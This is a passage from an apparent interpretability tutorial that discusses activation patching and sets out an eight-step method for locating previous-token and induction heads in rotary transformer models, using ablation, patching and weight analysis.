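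Patching keeps the head's output realistic, but its result depends on the second prompt. Sheng and Fu (2026) point out in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* that, in the indirect object task, swapping the two names can make different heads appear necessary than rewriting the sentence does. If the prompts differ in one token, patching a single diffuse head may have too small an effect to detect, so it is better to patch the candidate heads together. Replacing the whole prompt makes the effect larger but also changes everything else that a diffuse head reads.

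Some interventions change only part of a head, as when Li removes the imaginary parts. Others act across several heads, as when VPD removes shared pieces. ACC++ removes individual signals that a head receives. These interventions are more useful after a broader ablation has shown that a head or group of heads matters.

### An order of checks for an unfamiliar rotary model

Suppose nobody has looked for the induction circuit in a model that rotates every dimension of its heads. The steps below start with the tests that rotation doesn't distort and end with an analysis of the weights.

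1. **Check that the model can do induction.** Repeat a sequence of about 50 random tokens and compare the loss on the two copies. If the second copy is much easier, continue. If not, try more repetitions, because too little repetition can hide a working circuit, as it seems to have done in Pythia-160M. If the model still fails, there may be no working circuit to find.

2. **Score the attention patterns.** Record each head's average attention at every offset, its total attention to the induction targets and its attention to the start token. If there are sharp previous-token heads in earlier layers and sharp induction heads in later ones, go to step 4. If there are none, go to step 3.

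3. **Look for weak preferences.** Lower the threshold and recalculate attention without the start token. Xu found that a selectivity of 2 was above the noise in all five models checked and kept about 21–38% of heads for further testing. If several heads in one layer share a weak preference for the previous token, treat them as one group. If no group favours offset 1, look for heads that gather information from further back. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) found such heads in Qwen2.5 models, where they supported the induction heads on a task that depends on longer context.

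4. **Remove each candidate group as a whole.** Use mean ablation with varied prompts, and compare the result with at least ten random groups that have the same number of heads in each layer. Measure the correct token's log-probability as well as accuracy. If the damage is greater than in every random group, go to step 5. If it isn't, add the next heads in the ranking and try again, because the group may be incomplete. Don't treat the cutoff as exact. Sheng and Fu found that two models' top-ten lists overlapped much less when they broke ties at random. If predictions improve, go to step 5 to look for heads that work against the task.

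5. **Test the heads separately.** Remove each head on its own, then remove the whole group and restore one head at a time. If one head accounts for most of the effect both times, it makes sense to call it the model's previous-token or induction head. If single removals do little but restoring any one head repairs much of the damage, the heads are redundant. If removing a head helps, take it out of the group and repeat step 4.

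6. **Test the link between the groups.** Take a prompt that contains A B and later returns to A. Make a second prompt in which a different token replaces the first A. Record what the previous-token heads write at B in the second prompt, and patch it into the first. If the induction heads' scores for B fall relative to those for other tokens, and the model then gives B a lower probability, the link is probably real. If only the probability falls, the previous-token heads are affecting the prediction by another route. If neither changes, return to step 3, because other heads may be supplying the information. The model might also use the route seen in GPT-2, which retrieves the position of the earlier copy.

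7. **Repeat the ablation on ordinary text.** Choose places where the correct next token has followed the current one before. If the same heads matter, the result isn't limited to random tokens. If they don't, look for fuzzy or concept-level induction heads.

8. **Use the weights to explain the result.** Compute positional kernels for the previous-token heads, including any bias terms, and check whether they peak at offset 1. For the induction heads, use a score that includes the rotation or avoids it, such as the key-only score. If a kernel has no peak although the head passed the earlier tests, try content vectors from real activations before changing the head's label. The head may get its position signal from the residual stream instead of the rotation.
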